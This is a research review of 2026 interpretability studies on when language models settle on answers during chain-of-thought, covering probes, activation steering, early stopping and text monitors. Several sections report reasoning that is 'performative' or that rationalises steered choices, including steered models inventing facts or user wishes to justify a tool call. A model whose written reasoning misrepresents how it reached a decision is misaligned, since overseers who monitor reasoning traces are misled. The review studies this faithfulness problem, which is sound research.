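Pushing a network's activations can change its output just by disrupting the network. Researchers therefore compare the chosen direction with unrelated directions of the same length, applied at the same place and time. One random direction is not enough, because some happen to have large effects. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its directions with both random directions and ones derived from shuffled labels. The results from the two kinds of control differed more in spread than in average, so each comparison has to account for that spread.

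Zhang and colleagues' experiment with attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry out attention, shows why comparisons with randomly chosen heads matter. They picked the heads whose activity best predicted the model's leaning between "yes" and "no". Pushing these heads along the predictive direction moved the leaning by an average of 0.026 in the intended direction, while the same kind of push to randomly chosen heads moved it by 0.070. The heads that best predicted the leaning were therefore not the most effective ones for changing it.

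A probe's weights may also point in the wrong direction for steering. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so steering along its weights would change both units, even though the second contains no signal. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, the weights had a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 (Llama) and 0.23 (Qwen) with the pattern that described how the two classes of state actually differed, where 1 would mean the same direction.

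The same study includes a closely matched steering control. The Llama model answered 46 per cent of questions correctly without reasoning. When the researchers turned its last internal state before the answer towards the average of the successful states from that question's chain of thought, accuracy rose to 80 per cent. Turning it towards the average of the failed states from the same chain reduced accuracy to 9 per cent. Both averages came from the same text and layer, so general disruption probably does not explain the gain. But the researchers used the correct answers to sort the states, so the direction may have supplied information the model would not otherwise have used. The result shows that steering in this direction can produce a correct answer, but not that the model was already heading for one.

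*Refit the Probe* argues that deleting the single direction a probe found does not test whether a model needs the information that direction carries. That information may remain elsewhere in the activations, where a newly trained probe could still find it.

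## When does a language model's answer stop changing as it reasons?

Five studies from 2026 found that a language model's answer often stops changing well before its reasoning ends. In many settings, a third or more of the reasoning comes after that point. However, most of these measurements were made by looking back over finished runs, and even a process driven by coin tosses to the very end has a last moment when its leading answer changes. Stopping the reasoning early, without knowing how it would have continued, gives better evidence. This often preserves accuracy on easy questions, but the results on hard ones are mixed.

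### A preference that settles before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues asked a small Qwen model questions such as whether *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* is even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue straight away with each answer:

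δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

P(yes) is the total probability of the phrasings that count as "yes", P(no) is the same for "no", and δ is the log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)). Both probabilities can be tiny, because the model is usually about to write something else. If P(yes) is 0.0008 and P(no) is 0.0001, then δ is ln 8, or about 2.1, and "yes" has 89 per cent of their combined probability.

Three definitions turn the log-odds into a clock:

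- Answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text.
- Commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which the eventual answer leads, δ is at least 2 away from zero (a share of 88 per cent), and the lead never changes hands again before onset.
- Lead is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

Suppose a model answers "yes" at token 43, and δ is 3 at token 10, −1 at token 20, 1 at token 30, 2.5 at token 33 and 1.5 at token 38. The commitment time is token 33, so the lead is 10 tokens. Token 10 doesn't count because "no" was ahead at token 20, and token 30 doesn't count because the margin was too small. The dip at token 38 doesn't change the commitment time because "yes" was still ahead.

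The table gives the results in tokens, including a repeat with more tightly controlled output formats.

| Question | Runs | Mean onset | Mean lead | Mean lead in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, reworded | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is *a* + *b* greater than *c* + *d*? | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

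A minority of long leads raised the averages in the first three rows, where the medians were only 9 or 10 tokens. The line before the verdict also says "even" or "odd", which nearly reveals the answer a few tokens early. If the repeat used similar lines, a lead of about four tokens may mean only that the preference settled once the text had revealed the answer. In the comparison task, the preference settled after about five tokens, before the model had written much of the working, perhaps because it is often obvious from the four numbers which pair is larger.

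The log-odds track the answer the model is going to write, whether or not it is correct. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong. In 8 of those 10, the log-odds settled on the wrong answer before the model wrote it, by a mean of 18.6 tokens.

Probes trained to read these log-odds transferred poorly to a prompt with new wording, and rescaling their predictions did not help. The probes did better when only the answer words changed (a correlation of about 0.7). A probe trained on one prompt therefore can't simply replace the calculation on another.

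Steering also had little effect. At the strongest setting, Zhang and colleagues moved the log-odds in the intended direction at 68 per cent of the points they tested. The average shift was only 0.115, while δ was typically 2.58 from zero. The leading answer changed at 1.6 per cent of points, and no final answers changed in a small test. They did not compare steering before and after commitment time, which could have shown whether the answer becomes harder to change.

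Commitment time in this experiment also differs from commitment in the strict sense. The model always took its highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the prompt fixed the whole text from the start, and rerunning it couldn't show when the preference formed. The experiment also can't show whether a randomly sampled token after commitment time could have changed the answer under ordinary sampling.

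### Finding the moment only in hindsight

Commitment time depends on the eventual answer and on everything that happens before onset, so nobody can identify it while the model is still writing. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that uses only what the model has written so far. It stops at the first token where δ is at least 2 away from zero and the same answer has led at the last three available tokens. In the three versions about even sums, the rule stopped almost immediately, because the log-odds strongly favoured one answer before the model had added anything. The answer the rule chose matched the model's final answer only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

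The log-odds are therefore a poor estimate of the probability, given everything so far, that a run will end in a particular answer (the final-answer forecast). In the comparison task, the simple rule was right 95 per cent of the time. Rules tuned on some runs and tested on others were right 90 to 100 per cent of the time across the four versions, but they did not use the first 35 to 75 per cent of the response, and each test covered only 19 to 29 runs.

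Another approach is to cut off a model's reasoning at a given point and see what it answers, which is its stop-now answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. They then looked for the last time the stop-now answer changed.

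Qwen3-4B reportedly changed its answer in only 32 per cent of queries, and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last switch. Both figures vary widely between tasks.

| Task | Stop-now answer never changed | Average switches | Average switches after smoothing | Tokens after last switch (share of reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 555 (36%) |
| Mathematics with short answers | 19% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 847 (43%) |
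| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 148 (65%) |
| Choosing a software tool | 98% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 647 (41%) |

The last column seems to cover only runs with at least one switch, since all the reasoning would count in runs without a switch. If so, the figure for choosing a tool is based on about 2 per cent of the runs.

Many of the switches lasted three sentences or fewer before the model returned to its previous answer. Datta and colleagues treat these as local instability and smooth them out by counting a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences. This seems reasonable for finding lasting changes, but a model that stopped during a brief switch would still have given a different answer.

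The running-sum network described earlier shows how little a last switch proves on its own. It adds or subtracts 1 at random at each of 100 steps and outputs the sign of the total, so its stop-now answer is the sign of the sum so far. A standard result about random walks, the arcsine law, gives the approximate chance that the last switch has happened by step *n*:

chance = (2/π) × arcsin(√(n/100))

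The chance that the last switch has already happened is one in three by step 25 and one in two by step 50. On average, half of the steps come after the last switch, even though every step is a separate coin toss that counts equally toward the sum. The sum is at or next to zero when the last switch happens, so replacing the later tosses with new ones would change the outcome about half the time.

Datta and colleagues estimate that, across their models and tasks, about half of all reasoning tokens come after the model last changes its answer. Language models needn't work like the running-sum network, but this figure could come from either a model that settled halfway or one whose answer depended on chance throughout. To tell which, researchers would need to sample fresh continuations from the same point or use a forecast they had checked against the final answers.

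### When the text lags behind

Researchers can also compare the model's internal activity with the text it has written so far. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

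Three methods predicted the model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning. A probe read the model's activations, the model itself had to stop reasoning and answer immediately, and a monitor, which was a separate language model, read the text so far. The probe combined activations from many tokens because a probe that used a single token scored close to chance. The monitor had to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet support a conclusion, which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

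On the easier questions, the probe and the stop-now answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor took much longer to catch up. On the hard questions, all three started low and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise. A difference near zero means the text and the internal signal become more informative at about the same pace.

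| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but the text doesn't show it. The comparison is good evidence that reading the text can miss a strong early preference, but weaker evidence of an early decision, since an initial leaning that usually turns out to be right would produce the same gap. The instruction to reply "N/A" also guarantees some delay on easy questions, because the monitor has to wait for the text to reach a conclusion even when both models might be able to recall the answer immediately.

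DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered less often, using words such as "wait", in runs where a probe's reading stayed high from the start. In its answers to MMLU-Redux, the reading stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout 215 of 522 runs. In those runs, 2.0 per cent of steps contained backtracking, a realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5 per cent in the others. Within a run, though, these moments did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

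In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at each reasoning step, using nine open-weight models and seven sets of questions. For their internal measure, they use the logit lens, which shows the token that an intermediate layer would favour, and count the model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3. They also check whether the correct answer has appeared in the written reasoning so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average. In 58.0 per cent of 168,302 mismatches, the reasoning continued while the answer's probability barely changed.

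Because this measure tracks the correct answer, it can miss commitment to a wrong one. If a model settles on a wrong answer in its first sentence and never mentions the correct one, the internal measure stays at "not committed" and the text measure at "not reached", so the two appear perfectly synchronised throughout the run. Li and colleagues analyse correct and incorrect responses separately, which helps with interpretation but doesn't show when the model committed to the wrong answer. The text measure can also trigger too early, when a sentence mentions the correct answer only to consider it.

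*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the point at which a correct answer is first available from the point after which the answer is correct at every check. It defines commitment as the second point, so it doesn't count a model that settles on a wrong answer as having committed.

The choice of rule can considerably change when a model appears to commit to an answer in the same run. Suppose a model is reasoning about whether 221 is prime, and its stop-now probability of "not prime" is 0.40 before it writes anything. After each of the first five sentences, the probability is 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.97, and it stays above 0.97 from then on. The more probable answer last switches at sentence 3. If commitment requires a margin of 2 in the log-odds, it comes at sentence 5. If it requires only a probability of 0.3 for "not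 prime", the correct answer, it comes before the first sentence.

### Do answers form by a jump or a ramp?

On GPQA-Diamond, the average accuracy of the probe and the stop-now answers rises gradually, but this doesn't show that any single answer forms gradually. As with the brain recordings, sudden jumps at different points in different runs would produce the same gradual rise in the average.

Single runs give some evidence of jumps. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 is asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicts the Python 2 answer with about 90 per cent confidence until step 38, when the model writes that the two versions differ and the prediction changes sharply. On a question about a historical term, the probe's confidence stays above 90 per cent throughout, while the model works through all four options three times in its text.

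Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for jumps systematically. After every sentence, they made the model answer and recorded its confidence, the probability of its top choice. They call the sentence that produces the largest single rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In the example about 221, that would be sentence 5.

The tests covered three open-weight models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, most confidence values were near either the level without reasoning or the final level. The largest rise in a run, which marks the boundary, was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between the no-reasoning and final levels in every run, and nearly all the answers the model gave when made to stop reasoning matched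 its final one. This had to be checked because the largest rise could lead to an answer that the model later abandons.

The sample is somewhat biased towards visible jumps. Scalena and colleagues dropped runs in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore rose by at least 0.5 in every run they kept, though the rise could have been spread over many sentences.

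A steady climb in the log-odds also looks more abrupt when converted to probability. Suppose the log-odds rise by 4 with each sentence, from −10 to −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. The probability goes from almost 0 to 0.12, 0.88 and then almost 1. The largest rise, 0.76, is more than six times the next largest, 0.12, although the log-odds climbed at a constant rate. A slower climb would spread the rise over more sentences, so the result of Scalena and colleagues still suggests that models usually go from unsure to confident within a few sentences. It doesn't rule out a gradual buildup in the log-odds before that, or within a sentence.

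Even a real jump in a model's answer can have more than one explanation. If a model testing whether 221 is prime finds that it equals 13 × 17, that evidence is decisive and the answer should change at once. A chance choice of word could cause an equally sudden change.

Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave confident answers when made to stop reasoning, but later dropped them. Scalena and colleagues compared separately sampled runs on the same problem and found that the sets of dropped answers overlapped heavily (a median of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets). This favours evidence over chance, because answers that came mainly from unlucky draws should vary more between runs. But some of the dropped answers may be intermediate results that the model reported because the experimenters demanded an answer.

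The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. It came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning for a model from Google's Gemma family and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues contrast this with Boppana and colleagues' finding that difficulty matters most. The two results may be compatible, because removing questions a model can answer without reasoning removes many of the easy ones.

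### Stopping at commitment

If an answer has settled, stopping the model at that point shouldn't change it. This is a fairer test than finding the last time the answer changed in a finished run, because a stopping rule must be applied without seeing the rest of the run. All three studies that forced answers also trained probes to determine when to stop.

| Study | Model and questions | Reasoning saved | Effect on accuracy |
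|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% | Keeps 97% of full accuracy |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33% | Keeps 101% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500, early stop | 39% | Keeps 89% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500, cautious stop | 26% | Keeps 98% |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice and mathematics | 500 tokens | Falls by less than 2% |

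The figures for DeepSeek-R1, which use a threshold of 95 per cent confidence, come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI research company where most of the study's authors work. The probe was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer roughly matched how often that answer turned out to be the final one. Once its confidence reached 95 per cent, the answer was therefore unlikely to change. This is the best evidence in these studies that answers to easy questions often settle early.

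Scalena and colleagues report that stopping early saves up to 55 per cent of the reasoning, but this is the highest median for any combination of model and question set. Gemma reached it on MATH-500, where the probe fired before the boundary in 16 per cent of runs and missed it in 25 per cent. For gpt-oss-20b on logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6 per cent of the reasoning and reduced accuracy from 97 to 86 per cent. This may be because the probe, trained on mathematics problems, misjudged when to stop, or because the answers settled late.

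Stopping early can also change individual answers without changing overall accuracy. If five answers in 100 are wrong because the model stopped early, and five others are right for the same reason, accuracy is unchanged but ten answers are different. The 101 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 means that the model answered at least one question correctly only because it stopped early.

### What the later text can still do

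Once a model's answer stops changing, the rest of its reasoning seems redundant, and some experiments support this. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps at which the answer's probability barely changed, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more.

Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a set of difficult mathematics problems and raised or lowered numbers in it by 1 to 5. To test the text after the boundary, they kept the full reasoning and changed only numbers in that part. To test the text before the boundary, they cut the reasoning off there and changed numbers in what remained. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

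| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, although the comparison is somewhat uneven because the model had no later text to help it recover when the earlier numbers were wrong. But when half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28 per cent of runs, so the model was still using text that came after its answer had supposedly settled. In an ordinary run, that text still has an influence, but the answer doesn't change because the text is consistent with it.

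Checking an answer is useful even though it usually changes nothing. Suppose a model checks its answer in each of 100 runs, confirming 97 and correcting 3. In the 97 runs, the answer the model would have given if stopped stayed the same throughout the check, so the check looks redundant in hindsight. But nobody could have known beforehand which 3 runs needed it. Goodfire similarly argues that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning even when it is confident.

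Forcing an answer also interferes with the process being measured, because the added words push the model to choose when it might have continued deliberating. In addition, the top choice can stay the same while the probabilities behind it shift. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that later text might help the model calibrate its confidence or deal with follow-up questions. A test that records only the final answer would not detect either use.

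## Is the choice already there before reasoning begins?

A probe can often predict a language model's choice before the model writes any reasoning. Studies from 2026 found this for decisions to call an outside tool and for simple yes-or-no judgements, but not for multi-step arithmetic, where the answer became readable only as the model worked it out. The early signal is good evidence that the prompt makes the model lean strongly toward one choice, but weaker evidence that the model has already decided, because the probe may detect a feature of the prompt that usually goes with that choice. The studies also steered the models, but the steering was strong enough that it could have created choices rather than revealed existing ones.

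### Choosing whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues gave two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with descriptions of any available tools, such as a weather service. The model could call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no tool was suitable. One set of requests, When2Call, tests this choice. The other comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and mixes requests that a tool can easily fulfil with requests that match none of the tools.

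Probes read the activations just before the first reasoning token and at several later points. Their results are given as ranking scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, the score dropped, but it recovered to nearly 1 by the end.

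The first and last readings agreed in over 80 per cent of cases. If each reading favoured a tool 57 per cent of the time, as the correct answers in When2Call do, two unrelated readings would agree 51 per cent of the time. The agreement is well above chance, but the last reading still differed from the first in up to one case in five.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It may also occur because each probe reads a single token, and reasoning often opens with generic words such as "The user is asking". The model can still attend to the end of the prompt, so the dip need not mean that it has lost any information.

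To test whether the early signal affects the choice, the researchers took the models' average activations just before reasoning in runs with a tool call and subtracted the average from runs without one. They steered the models by adding this vector to encourage a tool call or subtracting it to discourage one, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The table shows the percentage of choices that flipped among 100 test examples for each direction. The steering strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they were 10, 20 and 30.

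| Model and benchmark | Direction of push | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Towards a tool | 16% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Away from a tool | 10% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Towards a tool | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Away from a tool | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Towards a tool | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Away from a tool | 10% | 9% | 11% |
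| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Towards a tool | 29% | 52% | 79% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Away from a tool | 9% | 27% | 58% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no choices flipped. The effect is therefore specific to the tool direction, although they tested only one unrelated direction.

Qwen3-4B can also answer without reasoning, and it was harder to steer when it did. On When2Call, the strongest push towards a tool flipped 62 per cent of choices with reasoning and 29 per cent without. This difference is surprising if the reasoning only reflects a decision the model has already made. The push acted on every token, so a longer text gave it more chances to have an effect, but much of that effect still seems to have passed through the reasoning.

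### Reasons for a changed choice

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Normally the model writes that it cannot play music and declines. Under the strongest push, it still writes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then concludes that the correct action is to set it to 100.

Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered reasoning with the original and sorted the changes into categories. They agreed on the category for 161 flips towards using a tool, counted across both steered models and both benchmarks. In 156 of these, the steered model either made up facts, settings or user wishes, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument.

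By contrast, in 61 of the 88 flips away from a tool on which the judges agreed, the reasoning hedged at length or wavered between actions. For example, when a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether it also needed the state, wrote almost three times as much as it had without steering, and asked for more information instead of searching. In some other cases, the model hedged or wavered in a similar way but kept its original choice. When asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, it wrote 3.6 times as much and then made the same tool call as before.

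Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a flip instead of resisting it, which is a concern for anyone who relies on that text to understand a model. But the categories partly follow from the set-up. If no tool is suitable, any argument for calling one has to invent something or dismiss an obstacle. The push also acted throughout the reasoning, so these examples don't show that the model chose first and added the reasons afterwards.

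### Yes-or-no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, studied five smaller models that their developers had not specially trained to reason. The models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, answered four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether an action is socially acceptable
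- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of some objects

The researchers used a probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They also took responses with correct answers and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it slightly to imply the opposite answer. The table gives averages across the five models.

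| | Anachronisms | Social | Sport | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score before reasoning | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.748 |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 78% | 86% | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 80% | 86% | 82% | 78% |
| Answer changed after an ellipsis | 7% | 1% | 24% | 6% |
| Answer changed after wrong reasoning | 68% | 18% | 36% | 32% |

Cox and colleagues explain the weak result on logic by noting that reasoning helps most there, so the model presumably works out the answer as it writes. This is plausible, but not all the results fit. Reasoning helped almost as much with sport, where the probe did much better. The larger Gemma model gained 24 percentage points from reasoning on logic, more than any other model, yet its logic probe was the best of the five (0.878).

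The anachronism results show most clearly that a predictable answer can still depend on the reasoning. The probe predicted those answers almost perfectly, but wrong reasoning changed 68 per cent of them. In an undisturbed run, the answer may well have been settled before the reasoning began, since the model would usually have written reasoning that supported the predicted answer. But that reasoning apparently still helped produce it.

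Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction at every token after the prompt, and report that this flipped the answer in over half of cases. It always flipped more answers than equally strong steering in random directions, especially in the two largest models. Random steering also changed many answers, levelling off at around half, as one would expect if the model had begun to guess. At high strengths, the models often failed to give a readable answer.

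Another model, GPT-5-mini, classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 flipped answers. It found 47 texts with a false premise that supported the wrong answer, 40 with true premises that did not support it, and 108 with both faults. It judged the other 5 sound. Cox and colleagues argue that the 47 show intact reasoning, because the model has to choose false premises that fit the answer. They also argue that in the 40 with true premises, the steering must have affected the answer without going through the text.

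The second argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the route began before the reasoning. The steering was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it could have forced the last few words. More than half of the sample had both faults, which suggests that the steering often disrupted the model generally.

The method worked less well on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models depend more on what they write. The architecture may also be responsible. The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique, but they could still predict its tool calls before it began to reason.

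### Walking to the car wash

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study of Qwen3-8B, uses a prompt in which the user wants to wash a car, says the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, driving in 10, and neither in 6. Reasoning helped only slightly, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came after reasoning.

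Jo looked for the answer in the model's activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In 22 runs, Jo took a reading just before the first recommendation in the text, which Jo calls the "commitment". The oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking, but in only 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts.

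But the oracle also answered "walk" in 5 of the 6 runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default, which long reasoning occasionally overrides late. But the model was about to write its recommendation, so even a late switch should have happened by then. The oracle may instead have detected that the question suggests walking. On either explanation, an answer of "walk" did not mean that the outcome was settled.

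The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When the activations came from the recommendation to walk itself, the oracle was right in 11 of 16 runs if Jo asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive, but in only 2 if Jo asked what answer the model was going to give. The readings didn't rise significantly over the course of a response. Jo calls this part of the study preliminary because it covers one question, one model, one layer and very few runs.

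### Arithmetic worked out on the way

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems that require finding one value before another, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the model writes out the steps, finding first that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The models solved nearly all of these problems. The researchers trained a separate probe at every token and layer to read the value of each letter, and used different sums for training and testing so that the probes could not rely on memorisation.

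Before the reasoning, the best probe for A in Qwen2.5-7B was right 18 per cent of the time. Five of the nine models in the study scored exactly 17.8 per cent, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. B, which takes only one addition to compute, was partly readable in Qwen2.5-7B, with 51 per cent accuracy. During the reasoning, accuracy for both letters rose to nearly 100 per cent, typically a few tokens before the number appeared in the text.

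Kudo and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a different problem. The model often gave the other problem's answer when they did this in the relevant part of the reasoning, but its answer rarely changed when they did it in the original question. The replacements came from ordinary runs, so this test doesn't rely on unnaturally strong interventions. However, the researchers kept the reasoning text fixed, and a model that has "A = 1 + 5" in front of it no longer needs anything it worked out while reading the question. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on the reasoning, but it can't show how far the early activations shape what the model writes.

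The simplest explanation for why the probes did not find the values earlier is that the model had not yet calculated them, since the probes easily found them later. But the model could also have stored the answer in a more complicated form that the probes missed.

### What the tasks have in common

Kudo and colleagues suggest that the apparent conflict with the probe results of Cox and colleagues comes from differences between the tasks. A model can often judge a sentence about sport from general knowledge in a single pass. The arithmetic problems used by Kudo and colleagues require intermediate results, and so do the logic questions, on which the probes of Cox and colleagues were weakest. Boppana and colleagues found a similar difference between questions that mostly require recall and graduate-level science questions. Tool choices are usually closer to recall, because the prompt contains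 both the request and the list of tools.

The kind of answer also matters. Suppose a model has worked out only that 48 + 57 is about 100. That is enough to predict a "yes" to whether the sum exceeds 80, but not enough to give its last digit. Partial information can favor one answer to many yes-or-no questions, whereas the arithmetic probes had to identify an exact digit. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that the preference settled early when the model compared two sums, and later when it had to say whether a sum was even.

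### Does an early signal show a decision?

A state before the reasoning predicts the model's choice, and pushing the model along the corresponding direction changes that choice. Together, these results seem to show early intent in the functional sense, but both could occur in a model that has not yet represented any choice.

Suppose that before reasoning, a model's activations encode only whether one of the tools suits the request. A tool is suitable in 50 of 100 prompts. After reasoning, the model calls a tool in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50, perhaps because some requests lack a detail that the tool needs. A probe that detects only suitability would score 0.90 at predicting whether the model calls a tool. Steering the model along the probe's direction would make an unsuitable tool seem suitable, and the model would then argue for using it in its reasoning, much like in the "Baby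 Shark" example.

Cox and colleagues doubt that their probes found a state that encodes "my answer is A". When they converted the probe directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social questions. They argue that such a concept can still be called a "pre-committed answer" if it is enough to determine the answer in context. This is fair when the question is whether an action is inappropriate, because the judgement and the answer are nearly the same. It is less convincing for tool calls, since a model can recognise that a tool is suitable and still ask for more information first.

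A probe used before the model samples any tokens also cannot predict the effects of sampling. If the model calls a tool in 7 out of 10 runs on the same prompt, no probe can tell in advance which 7. A high probe score shows that the prompt largely determines the choice, but the cause could be an early decision, a strong leaning, or reasoning that reliably reaches the same conclusion. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the prompt text would help, as *Why2Speak* did for a different decision. Testing prompts that suit a tool equally well but lead to different choices would also help.

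The steering was also very strong. According to the formula in each paper, a strength of 1 would move the average activation for one choice to the average for the other. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of up to 30, and Cox and colleagues up to 20, and both kept steering while the model wrote. Steering that strong could produce a choice the model was not inclined to make at all. A more informative test would steer at a natural strength, and only before the reasoning begins. If the choice still followed the steering, that would be much stronger evidence that the early state is an intent.

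The best sign that the tool choices were settled is the control with the unrelated direction, where the model's choice never changed despite the added disturbance. If the model also sampled its tokens at random in those runs, as reasoning models normally do, this would mean that the prompt had fixed nearly all of these choices. It would still not show that the model had represented the choice before it reasoned.

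For now, a strong initial leaning explains the results on tools and yes-or-no questions at least as well as an early decision does. The arithmetic results fit the evidence reading, in which the model settles on an answer as it works through the steps.

### Prediction without intent

An early warning that a model is likely to refuse a request is useful whether or not the model has decided to refuse. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) built probes for this that make a prediction only when they are confident. They trained each probe on the last token of the prompt, then used separate examples to find the lowest confidence level above which at least 90 per cent of its predictions were right. If the probe's confidence is below that level, the system lets the model write its answer as usual.

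On 27 sets of classification questions, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's computation by an average of 65 per cent, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points. The probes could also predict whether the model would refuse. They made confident predictions for about 83 per cent of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, but for only about 15 per cent of one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. They did somewhat worse when the model wrote longer responses, which leave more room for the outcome to change.

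Ashok and May could not predict whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, and they suggest that doing so requires knowledge the model doesn't have. *No Answer Needed* reports more success with trivia questions, where probes that read only the question predicted whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. A model may therefore have some information about the limits of its knowledge, at least when the task is to recall facts.

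Another approach is to predict the activations that will occur during the answer. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes models that do this from the prompt's activations, then apply a behaviour probe to the prediction. One version did better than a probe applied directly to the prompt in all four groups of behaviour tested, though sometimes only slightly. The direct probe could not distinguish between the four answers sampled for each prompt, so it had to give them all the same score.

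Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied probes to language models that forecast world events from news articles. The models give a confidence level with each answer, but they tend to be overconfident. When the 8-billion-parameter Eternis-Forecaster stated a confidence of about 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time. A probe that read the model's activations late in the reasoning was no better than the stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, but its probabilities were closer to the actual accuracy, with an average gap of 4 percentage points compared with 9 for the stated confidence.

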